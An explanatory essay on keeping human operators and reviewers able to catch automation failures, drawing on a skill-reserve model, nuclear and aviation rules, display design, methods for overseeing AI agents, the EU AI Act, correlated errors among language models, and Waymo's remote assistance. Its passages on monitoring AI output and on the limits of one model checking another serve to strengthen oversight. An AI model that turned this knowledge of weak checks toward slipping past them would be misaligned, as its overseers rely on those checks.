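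Hiding the machine's answer prevents people from deferring to it but doesn't make hard cases easier to judge. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. Across ten datasets, this was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. However, when the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person, who had not seen its answer, sided against it only 47 per cent of the time. People who received wrong advice that contradicted their own first judgement rejected it 80 per cent of the time, mostly because they rarely changed their minds at all. The procedure was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. A plant that wants a person mainly to catch the automation's mistakes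 might reasonably prefer people who keep to their first judgement.

Advice can also make people's errors more like the machine's. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, studied "unique human knowledge", the things people know that an AI does not. With AI advice, people became more accurate individually, but their answers grew more alike and their unique knowledge shrank. Simulations based on the experiments suggested that groups with AI advice would be far less effective than groups without it. This is an old result about weaker AI, and people working with today's models probably have less unique knowledge to lose. But the joint-miss formula depends on whatever they have left. An operator who takes advice might go from missing 1 fault in 10 to missing 1 in 20, but also come to miss nearly everything the alarm misses, which would leave the plant with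 almost no backup.

### Adding up the evidence

The joint-miss formula takes the operator's ability as given. Gan and Gan ask how much ability an organisation would choose to keep, knowing that skills fade and that maintaining them costs money. To compare people with machines, they use the sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which measures how well someone tells faulty cases from sound ones:

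d′ = z(share of faulty cases flagged) − z(share of sound cases flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Fifty per cent becomes 0, 5 per cent becomes −1.645 and 90 per cent becomes 1.282. An operator who catches half the faults and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound cases has a d′ of 1.645. An operator who catches half the faults but also flags half the sound cases has a d′ of 0.

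The mammogram readers show why the false alarms matter. On films with no marks, readers who had the program recalled 21 per cent of the patients with cancer and 6 per cent of those without, while readers who didn't have it recalled 46 and 12 per cent. The program's users were partly just more reluctant to recall anyone. But their d′ was also lower (roughly 0.7 against 1.1), so they seem to have been worse at telling patients with cancer from those without.

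When two sources of evidence are independent, their squared d′ values add. Suppose a fault raises the tank's level by 10 centimetres, and two gauges each have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Each gauge alone has a d′ of 1. Averaging them cuts the standard deviation to about 7 centimetres, which raises d′ to about 1.4, and 1.4 squared is 2. Gan and Gan treat a person and an automatic checker in the same way:

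d′² = baseline + trained human ability + checker

The baseline, 0.25 in the illustration, is what people could detect without training for the task. One imaginary organisation also has 2.46 of trained ability and a checker worth 6.25. The three add up to 8.96, and the square root of that total gives a d′ of about 2.99. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the organisation detects 91.1 per cent of errors. Without the checker, the total is 2.71 and the organisation detects 50 per cent at the same false-alarm rate.

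### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Each addition to the evidence usually helps less than the one before. The formula gives the benefit of adding one unit of trained ability to a workforce that has only the baseline, again with 5 per cent false alarms:

| Checker | Errors detected before | Errors detected after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 29.9% | 17.3 |
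| Worth 2.25 | 47.5% | 58.9% | 11.5 |
| Worth 16 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 0.2 |

For an organisation with the best checker, nearly all the benefit of the extra training comes on days when the checker is unavailable.

In the illustration, people lose 15 per cent of their trained ability each period. The organisation can replace it through training or by having people do some routine work by hand, which costs more than leaving that work to the machine. It chooses whatever minimises these costs plus the expected harm from missed errors. It knows that skills fade, and it bears all of the harm itself.

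Gan and Gan simulated three such organisations, each after a long spell with a working checker:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Trained ability | Errors detected with checker working | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 2.25 | All | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Worth 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Worth 16 | None | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

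When the checker first fails, the ranking reverses, and the organisation that had the best checker scores not far above the 12.6 per cent that untrained people would manage. It starts rebuilding human ability at once and closes most of the gap within ten periods, but that is too late if the accident happens in the first period.

These figures are simulated, and the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Gan and Gan prove for a simpler, two-period version that a better checker never leads the organisation to invest more in people, as long as extra skill is worth less alongside a better checker. That condition always holds if the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3 per cent, or if the checker can detect at least half the errors with only the baseline to help it. With a weak checker and a very strict limit on false alarms, extra skill and a better checker can instead make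 each other more valuable.

The result also depends on people's skill being useful while the checker is working. If the tank's operator did nothing until the alarm broke, making the alarm more accurate would not change the value of the operator's skill, but making it break less often would.

### Training that arrives too late

An organisation might plan to let skills fade and retrain people when the checker fails. Suppose it needs 1 unit of ability for every decision, loses 10 per cent each period, and has to wait four periods before new training helps. People must make the current decision and the next three with the ability they already have. If they start with 1, they will have 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have 1 left for the fourth decision, they must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.372. In general:

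starting ability = required ability ÷ (share surviving each period)^(delay − 1)

Training already under way reduces the starting ability needed. If a trainee who started earlier will add 0.2 in time for the third decision, 1.125 is enough.

The detection target determines the required ability. Catching 90 per cent of errors with 5 per cent false alarms takes a d′ of 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.926, or 8.56 when squared. After subtracting the baseline, trained people must supply 8.31, minus whatever other working instruments contribute. With the four-period delay, the organisation would have to start with 11.4, more than four times what the middle organisation in the simulation holds.

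Gan and Gan assume that working by hand during the failure doesn't restore skill. If it does, or if the checker comes back sooner, a smaller reserve is enough. The rule matters most to an organization like a hospital that loses its AI for several months and has to keep seeing patients. The tank's operator won't forget much in forty minutes and so needs no extra allowance for fading skill, but must have all the required ability at the start.

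### The cheapest plan and a guaranteed minimum

Suppose training costs $20,000 a year and raises an operator's chance of catching a fault during an alarm failure from 40 to 90 per cent. Suppose also that missing the fault costs $1 million. If such a fault occurs once in ten years, the training saves an average of $50,000 a year and is well worth buying. If it occurs once in a hundred years, the training saves an average of $5,000 a year, and a manager who wants the lowest expected cost will refuse it, leaving the operator with a 40 per cent chance of catching the fault when it occurs. Under a rule requiring a 90 per cent chance, the manager would have to buy the training in both cases.

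The manager's refusal makes sense if the goal is to minimise the total number of missed errors. Over a long simulated history, Gan and Gan's organisation misses 8.8 per cent of errors with the best checker and 15.0 per cent with the weakest, even though the best checker leaves it with a poor reserve. During interruptions alone, it misses 41.3 per cent with the best checker and 23.0 per cent with the weakest, so someone who cannot tolerate a single bad miss during an interruption has a reason to pay for more reserve.

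Keeping enough ability in reserve may add fairly little cost. Gan and Gan calculated the cost of always being able to detect at least half the errors without the checker, for organisations that start with the same ability. The organisations with the two weaker checkers would have no extra cost, because they already keep enough skill. For the one with the best checker, the cost per period would rise by about 15 per cent, from 0.701 to 0.807. That is still well below the 1.203 for the organisation with the middle checker, so with these parameters the argument is only against cutting practice after adopting a good checker.

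An organisation that bears only part of the harm will keep even less skill. If the middle organisation bore 30 per cent of the harm, its trained ability would be 0.57 instead of 2.46, and it would detect 23 per cent of errors when the checker first failed. Making it liable for all of the harm would only bring detection back to 50 per cent.

With a guaranteed minimum, nobody has to estimate how often a rare failure will happen. It is also more reliable when one event both disables the checker and causes errors, as when ice on Air France 447 falsified the airspeed readings and led the autopilot to disconnect. In such cases, an expected-cost calculation that assumes errors are equally common at all times will recommend too small a reserve.

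That calculation also depends on how long each interruption lasts, not only on the average time a checker is out of action. Two checkers may both be unavailable 20 per cent of the time, one in scattered single periods and the other in long stretches. In the simulation, long stretches make the first unit of trained ability more valuable once an interruption has begun (4.38 instead of 2.46) but less valuable while the checker works (1.98). The cheapest plan therefore delays some training until an interruption starts, but a plant with a slow training programme can't finish that training in time.

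### Accepting more false alarms

People can also catch more faults by becoming quicker to suspect one. If people in the organisation with the best checker accept a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent instead of 5 when the checker fails, they detect 50.6 per cent of errors instead of 21.5, with no extra skill. The same change raises detection in the middle organisation from 50.0 to 78.9 per cent. The trained ability needed to detect 90 per cent of errors falls from 8.31 to 4.26.

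Whether this is a good trade depends on what people do after a false alarm. The operator would now wrongly suspect 200 of every 1,000 sound readings instead of 50. The plant can probably manage that for a day if each suspicion means a walk to the sight glass, but it may not if each one means stopping production. Some precautions are also dangerous when the suspicion is wrong. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they feared there was too much water. Accepting more false alarms can make up for less skill only where the response to them is safe, and somebody has to know the process well enough to judge which responses are safe.

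### Testing the assumptions

In Gan and Gan's model, people know when the checker has failed, whereas the tank's operator doesn't know that the float has jammed. Suppose the checker fails silently, always sending the sort of signal it normally sends for a sound case, and people go on giving that signal its usual weight. By the same formulas, the share of errors the middle organisation detects then falls from 50 per cent to about 23. For the organisation with the best checker, it falls from 21.5 per cent to about 7, which is barely more than the 5 per cent of sound cases it flags by mistake. Its people had good reason to rely heavily on the checker, so a silent failure misleads them most. The simulated figures for a first failure are therefore optimistic for several of the accidents in which a sensor went wrong without anyone noticing.

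The model also deals with one specified kind of error at a time. Where a job needs several skills, Gan and Gan would give each its own target, rate of loss and training delay. An operator could have ample reserve for jammed floats and none for leaks. This is a serious limitation here, because the case for keeping a person on site is largely that they can handle faults nobody has specified. A plant can calculate its reserve for known faults and hope that the knowledge behind it, such as the rule that missing liquid must have gone somewhere, will carry over to others, but the model doesn't estimate how much of that knowledge will.

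People also don't combine evidence as well as the formula implies. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked people whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time, and compared their performance with seven strategies for combining the two judgements. People fell well short of the best strategy, which adds squared d′ values as Gan and Gan do, and came closest to the two least efficient. Showing them the strength of the aid's evidence, rather than only its verdict, made little difference. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports a similar shortfall when people compared faces.

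This makes the detection rates with a working checker look too high, but it doesn't affect the rates without one, because those depend only on people's own ability. It could either strengthen or weaken the incentive to maintain skills. If people half ignore the checker, their skill still matters on ordinary days and is worth maintaining, but if they accept its verdicts, their skill adds nothing while it works and the organisation has even less reason to pay for it. Shared blind spots are a separate problem, because evidence adds up fully only when the sources are independent, and the mammogram readers and the program plainly were not.

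Finally, Gan and Gan measure whether people detect an error, not how long they take. Their formula multiplies human skill by the number of inspection steps, four in the illustration, so it can give a rough idea of the effect of haste. If each step takes ten minutes, the forty minutes before the tank overflows are just enough for all four. An operator with the middle organisation's ability who starts twenty minutes late has time for only two, and the chance of detecting the fault falls from 50 to about 33 per cent. Detection also counts as success even if the diagnosis is wrong, so an operator could flag the reading of 1.9 metres as wrong, decide the tank must be nearly empty, open the valve further, and still score a success.

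## Ways to keep the ability and to test that it is there

Gan and Gan assign a cost to practice and training in their reserve model and assume that both work. A plant manager has to find out which kinds of practice and training work. An operator needs independent evidence, knowledge of the process, an up-to-date picture of it, time and authority, and no single remedy supplies all five. Practice mainly helps with knowledge and the up-to-date picture. Displays can supply evidence and save time. Neither practice nor displays help much if the operator expects to be punished for stopping the flow.

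### Hours on shift and faults in the simulator

US nuclear rules set a minimum amount of practice. Under *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, published online in the eCFR, a power reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. The operator must fill a crew position that requires a licence, so shifts spent as an extra person in the control room don't count. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under a licensed operator's direction before returning, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts. This should help the operator relearn how the plant works and find out its current state.

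But an operator could spend all seven shifts watching a reactor run normally. So the rules also require a yearly operating test and a retraining programme that covers a long list of faults, many of which operators can practise in a simulator. They practise some every year, such as a loss of electrical power and several kinds of coolant leak. One of these yearly drills covers cooling water that has reached boiling point, which operators at Three Mile Island failed to recognise.

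The two entries most like the jammed float are a malfunction of an automatic control system and the failure of a nuclear instrument. Operators have to practise these only every two years, but they practise controlling the steam generators or their water supply by hand every year. The two faults may need more frequent practice than manual control does, because unused mental skills fade faster than physical ones, according to a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues that Gan and Gan cite. However, the regulator can approve a different programme if a plant bases it on an analysis of the job, so some plants may practise these faults more often.

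The US rule for airline pilots is simpler. Gan and Gan report that pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. This is a reasonable way to maintain skill at take-offs and landings, but a pilot can do all three with every instrument working, so meeting the requirement is no evidence that the pilot could recognise a false airspeed reading. Similarly, if the tank's operator had to fill it by hand three times a quarter, they would learn how fast the level rises, which is useful, but might never see the signs of a jammed float.

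In 2013 the FAA, citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, both in training and on ordinary flights. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying. The FAA also had little way of knowing how often pilots flew by hand, or whether airlines had followed its advice. Since 2019, US airlines have also had to train pilots in a simulator to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings and to recover from a full stall, both of which the crew of Air France 447 failed to do. This training is closer to a real emergency than routine hand flying is, but pilots who know what the session will cover don't have to diagnose the fault.

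The nuclear rules may soon change. In February, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced in a set of slides, *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), that it was revising the rules for operators. In September it proposed a broad overhaul of reactor regulation that would allow more flexibility in licensing control-room staff, as gHale reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). The shift minimums described here were in force in mid-July.

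Companies building new reactors can also choose a separate set of rules, Part 53. The commission unveiled the final version on 25 March, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026). The Part 53 contents list on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US regulations, includes one section on training, examination and proficiency, another on "generally licensed" operators, and a third on "self-reliant-mitigation facilities". Judging by the name, these seem to be reactors meant to limit an accident without an operator's help.

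A simulator can't include a fault that nobody has thought of, because somebody has to program each one. Bainbridge therefore concluded that simulator training should teach general strategies. For example, an instructor at the tank could freeze the level sensor one week, add a leak the next and falsify a flow meter the week after. Memorising the three answers would not prepare an operator for a fourth fault, but learning to compare the liquid going in with the liquid coming out might.

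It is uncertain how far such strategies carry over. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review in which McGaghie and colleagues found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training did. Gan and Gan add that someone still has to check, for each task, whether designed exercises cover the range of cases people meet in routine work. The Boeing 747 pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings at their airlines handled the researchers' instrument faults no better than those who hadn't.

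### Displays that make a broken constraint visible

A well-designed display can spare the operator some of the reasoning. In Vicente and Rasmussen's ecological interface design, displays let people see at a glance the physical constraints that a working plant obeys.

For the small tank with the missing litres, a designer could draw the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, with a line joining their ends. The line is vertical when the two flows are equal. If 50 litres a minute are going in and 40 are coming out, the line leans and the level should be rising. A leaning line next to a motionless level would look wrong even to an operator who hadn't done the arithmetic. A leak, a stuck sensor and a bad flow meter would all produce the same picture, so the operator would still have to read the sight glass and shut the valves to find the cause.

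Researchers have tested such displays on faults that participants had no procedure for. In a 1997 study by Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente, six people ran a simulated plant with two water tanks almost every weekday for six months. Those whose display included the flows of mass and energy generally diagnosed faults more accurately than those who saw only the state of the equipment. With so few people, though, individual differences could explain much of the gap.

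Catherine Burns and colleagues reported a more realistic test in 2008, using licensed operators in a full nuclear simulator. Ecological displays improved the operators' situation awareness when they had no procedure to follow, mainly while they were still detecting the problem. The displays had no consistent advantage when the operators had a procedure. The improvement is encouraging because unforeseen faults have no procedures, but Burns and colleagues did not measure whether the operators found the right remedy.

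These displays also need plenty of working sensors. Reising and Sanderson warned in 2004 that installing only the minimum set of sensors could compromise diagnosis with an ecological display. The supervisors at Buncefield had no flow data for the pipeline, so they could not have used a display of the flows.

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) give similar design advice in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, which draws fourteen guidelines from a review of 120 articles. They recommend showing current readings alongside past and expected ones, and arranging data so that an unexpected event looks different from normal operation, even if the user can't yet say what it is. In complex and uncertain settings, they favour graphs that are always visible over messages that appear only under certain conditions. A permanent graph of the tank's readings could reveal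 a condition that nobody had thought to write a message for.

Jalaeian and colleagues revised the guidelines after two groups of practitioners, 8 and then 13 people, used them to evaluate technologies. The practitioners' comments are useful evidence about whether designers can apply the guidelines, but they don't show that the guidelines help operators find more faults.

### Working methods for people who review AI

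An operator with a good display may still look at the machine's answer first. The most direct remedy that Mitchell and colleagues list for people who oversee AI agents is to have users record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. This keeps the recommendation from shaping the first judgement and leaves a record to check later. At the tank, the operator would write "level probably too high, valve wide open" before the assistant program could recommend more inflow.

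There is reasonable evidence that this kind of friction helps. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think before they accepted AI advice reduced their reliance on wrong answers more than explanations did. People gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a company that chose its software by user satisfaction might well remove them. Holding to a first judgement also leads to errors when that judgement is wrong and the AI is right. Writing one down takes time, which may be scarce in an emergency.

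Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. Rotation gives people practice and a rest from monitoring, but it may not be enough to keep their skills from declining. The Polish doctors whose adenoma detection fell were already working without AI about half the time, though the cause of that fall is disputed.

An organisation can test whether a reviewer is still checking by putting a known mistake into the agent's output and seeing whether the reviewer catches it. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries. A miss can lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. To run such a test safely in a physical plant, a supervisor could freeze the tank level on the operator's screen, watch the true level on another gauge, and end the exercise well before the tank is full.

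An organisation could also look for warning signs in its records, such as people spending less time on each review but approving just as much, or seldom disagreeing with the agent as its work gets more complex. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. For example, if managers measured review time, reviewers could leave the window open for longer.

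Some of the proposed remedies concern authority. The person who approves an agent's work shouldn't benefit from approving it, and employers should drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking. At Buncefield, for example, better training in how gauges fail would not have removed the financial pressure on staff to keep the pipeline flowing.

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the harm to people's thinking is modest, and that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt. The distinction between results and actions is a good point, but some of the evidence that thinking is harmed comes only from users' own reports.

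They reply to the objection that better explanations and records will solve the problem by saying that better tools are necessary but not enough. Users seldom study every detail, explanations can be wrong, and no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session. The third objection is that people won't need to oversee AI once developers have aligned it, meaning that it reliably does what people want. They answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on the approvals of tired reviewers could make the problem worse. The tank example suggests a simpler answer, which is that even an aligned assistant program, set to keep the level at 2 metres, would still open the valve if it relied on the jammed float.

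Some of their proposals are new, and nobody has tested the whole set together. A practical advantage of breaks, rotation, planted errors and later audits is that they don't depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue.

### Testing people without the automation

Planting an error during ordinary work tests whether people use their ability to diagnose faults. Measuring the ability itself requires testing people without automation on new cases, some with faults and some without. Where real faults are too rare, Gan and Gan propose that testers create them, but the score then applies only to the kinds of fault the testers created.

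Suppose the tank's operator judges 100 faulty and 100 sound episodes in a simulator, and flags 50 of the faulty ones and 5 of the sound ones. The operator's sensitivity index, d′, is then 1.645. An operator who flagged 80 faulty and 40 sound episodes would catch 30 more faults but have a d′ of only about 1.1. In a very small test, an operator might flag no sound episodes. The formula would then give an infinite d′, which mainly shows that the test had too few cases.

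Even 100 cases of each kind leave a lot of uncertainty. Gan and Gan put the standard error of the first operator's d′ at about 0.25, so the true value could plausibly be between about 1.15 and 2.15. About three quarters of the variance comes from the sound cases, because the false-alarm rate is based on only five mistakes. Testing 400 sound cases instead of 100 cuts the standard error to 0.16. Sound cases are usually easier to collect than faulty ones, so this is a fairly easy way to improve the estimate.

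The test is accurate enough to show that the operator is far below a target of catching 90 per cent of faults with 5 per cent false alarms, which takes a d′ of 2.93. It is much worse at revealing a gradual decline. Suppose, as in Gan and Gan's illustration, that an operator loses 15 per cent of trained ability each period and gets no practice. The same approximation for the standard error gives the chance that a second test of the same size would show a statistically significant change:

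| Periods since the first test | Faults the operator would now catch | Chance that the tests reveal a change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 45% | 6% |
| 5 | 31% | 29% |
| 10 | 22% | 61% |

The 6 per cent is barely above the 5 per cent chance of a false result when nothing has changed. Each test would need roughly 7,000 faulty cases and as many sound ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the first period's loss, which is too many for one operator. Managers who tested staff every period and saw no significant drop between consecutive tests might conclude that the staff's skills were safe, even though most of those skills could have been lost over ten periods. Gan and Gan suggest longer intervals, more cases or combining the results of many people. Combined results can reveal a general decline, but they may hide one operator who has become much worse.

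Chance also distorts repeated scores. Someone who was lucky in the first test will probably score lower in the second without having forgotten anything. Gan and Gan's remedy is to divide each test into two independent halves and use one to correct for luck in the other. Plants should also record how much practice each person had, since job titles and attendance lists don't show who has been diagnosing faults.

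Testing the same people with the checker switched on shows how well they use it. Squared d′ values add when the sources are independent, so the middle organisation in Gan and Gan's illustration should have a squared d′ of 8.96 with its checker on. If the result were only 6.76, the shortfall of 2.2 could mean that people were deferring to the checker, ignoring it, or relying on the same information as it does. A checker that reports only "pass" or "fail" would also cause some of the shortfall. Retesting the checker alone on current work can reveal a failure that nobody has noticed.

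Gan and Gan suggest that organisations borrow the three main parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular unaided test and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. The minimum would depend on how many errors people must be able to catch rather than being a fixed number of hours. This would be better than counting take-offs. But d′ measures only detection, so an operator's test should also require identifying the right cause and responding safely.

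### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act regulates how companies design and use AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to Gan and Gan, Article 14 requires designers to make these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must also be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, and disregard or reverse them. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

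These duties match several of the operator's five requirements, and authority gets more attention than it did at Buncefield. But Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers are to stay competent while AI does the routine work, or how anyone should check that they could manage if part of the system became unavailable. The Act has no equivalent of the seven shifts or the annual test. An employer could train its overseers once, record their qualifications and never test them without the AI. The duty concerning automation bias may also be less effective than it seems, because training and instructions have not prevented that bias even in experts.

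An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Organisations that plan to introduce such a system could use the delay to test their staff before the AI takes over the routine work, which would give them a baseline for later tests.

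## When something other than a person can be the independent check

A company that tests its staff without the automation may find that they miss too many faults and that it can't afford the training they need. It could then try to make human diagnosis unnecessary, as Bainbridge recommended in 1983 for failures that develop within seconds. The argument now extends beyond such failures, because people who lose skills, defer to machines and misread unfamiliar faults seem to be a rather poor safeguard.

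### Stopping safely

If equipment can bring a process to a harmless state and keep it there until help arrives, nobody on site needs to know what went wrong. Suppose the tank above the furnace has a simple switch near the rim, wired directly to the inlet valve, that closes it if the level gets that high, whatever the float reads. If the float jammed, the plant would lose only an afternoon's production.

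Closing the inlet doesn't stop the whole system, though. If the float jams high, the tank empties, so a second switch near the bottom would have to shut down the process the tank feeds. If the liquid cools that process, cutting off the flow could itself cause an accident. Designers therefore have to work out what everything connected to the machine will do after it stops. Somebody also has to make sure the switches work, because the one at Buncefield didn't.

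Nuclear reactors can stop their chain reaction automatically within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 per cent of full power. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, three reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake. The tsunami that followed knocked out the power for cooling them, and all three cores melted. Some newer designs rely on gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself for 72 hours with no outside power and no action by the operators. People still have to refill the water eventually, but they have three days to call in experts. This assumes that operators won't interfere with the cooling, but they did at Three Mile Island.

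An aircraft in flight cannot stop when its instruments disagree, as a train can. It is not safe until it is on a runway, perhaps an hour or more away, and until then someone or something has to fly it using instruments that can be trusted. The crew therefore has to make at least part of the diagnosis.

A driverless car can brake in seconds, but it may stop somewhere dangerous. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car should not count as safely stopped if it pauses in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not. Smith has been pressing for a minimum standard in the engineering definition of a safe stop.

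### A second machine

It is much easier to use one machine to check another when the system they control can stop safely. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, that ran on two separately written programs. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red, and nobody had to decide at that moment which program was right. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps. A lasting disagreement disconnected the system, and the crew could still land using backup procedures. For a function that an aircraft can't do without, designers would need at least three programs and a vote among them.

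All these arrangements fail if the programs make the same mistake. To find out how often that happens, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification, without discussing it with one another. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed about 1 per cent of the tests. Two or more versions failed the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times if their failures had been independent.

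Some of the shared mistakes came from misunderstanding geometry. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot about 180 degrees. Shared failures involved versions from both universities, so keeping the programmers apart had not been enough to prevent them. Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than a calculation assuming independence would suggest, not that they are useless.

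*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Of the 48 versions that passed the first 200 tests, 27 then passed all million tests. But two or more versions failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Agents from different companies, writing in different programming languages, made the same error about the smallest circle that contains three points.

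Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. More than half of the 387 is due to one very poor version, which two better ones could easily outvote. When two of the three versions shared a mistake, that mistake won the vote, and the worst groups failed 419 times. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Combining five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain expected if the versions had failed independently.

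Language models share errors on other tasks too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A plant that buys the two best models may therefore get less independence than it expects.

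A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent right. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

A different model is still usually a better check than the same model asked twice. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested models on clicking the right place in an image. When both kinds of check were set to accept 93 per cent of answers, a second model caught 9 of GPT-6.1's 23 errors, while asking GPT-6.1 again caught 6. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but did not remove the blind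 spot they shared.

In these experiments the machines mostly worked from the same information. At the tank, a second AI model that reads the same float will probably also report that the level is low, even if it was trained very differently. A few lines of code comparing the inflow with the outflow could find the fault. A second machine's value depends on how many of the faults missed by the first it catches, so a plant manager should usually pay for another source of evidence before paying for another model.

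### Remote help during a power cut

The independent check can also be a person somewhere else, as Mission Control is for the space station. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco, relied partly on such people when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city on 20 December 2025.

Waymo (2026) told California's public utilities regulator in a filing that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. The first lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers took longer. Some cars waited at intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

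Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Not all of these were at dark traffic lights, and over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the local transportation authority, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. It also reports that workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and that they blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one wait lasted 53 minutes.

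The cars' driving skill was not the main problem. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

Such a backlog can build up when many cars ask for help at once. Suppose 20 remote workers each need a minute to answer a request. A single car would wait a minute, but if 300 cars asked at once, the last would wait 15 minutes, and by then it might be blocking other cars that had already received their answers. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote workers it has relative to the size of its fleet. No taxi company could afford to give each car as much support as Mission Control gives the space station.

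Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its cars that a whole region has lost power. In such an outage, the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights, a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo therefore dealt with a shortage of human checkers partly by no longer requiring the check. That is sensible if the cars handle dark lights reliably. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging evidence that they do, although Waymo didn't say how many a person had confirmed.

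Remote help suits problems that are rare, unrelated to one another and able to wait. It also needs a working connection, and Smith points out that a power cut could have cut that off too. An engineer on the phone could look after ten plants like the one with the tank if their floats jammed on different days. If a faulty software update disrupted all ten controllers on the same morning, nine plants would have to wait.

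### One pilot at the controls

Another way to reduce human backup, which aircraft manufacturers have proposed for the cruise part of long flights, is to keep two pilots but let one of them sleep. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), prepared for the European aviation regulator EASA, assessed having one pilot fly alone for two to two and a half hours while the other rested. It concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty.

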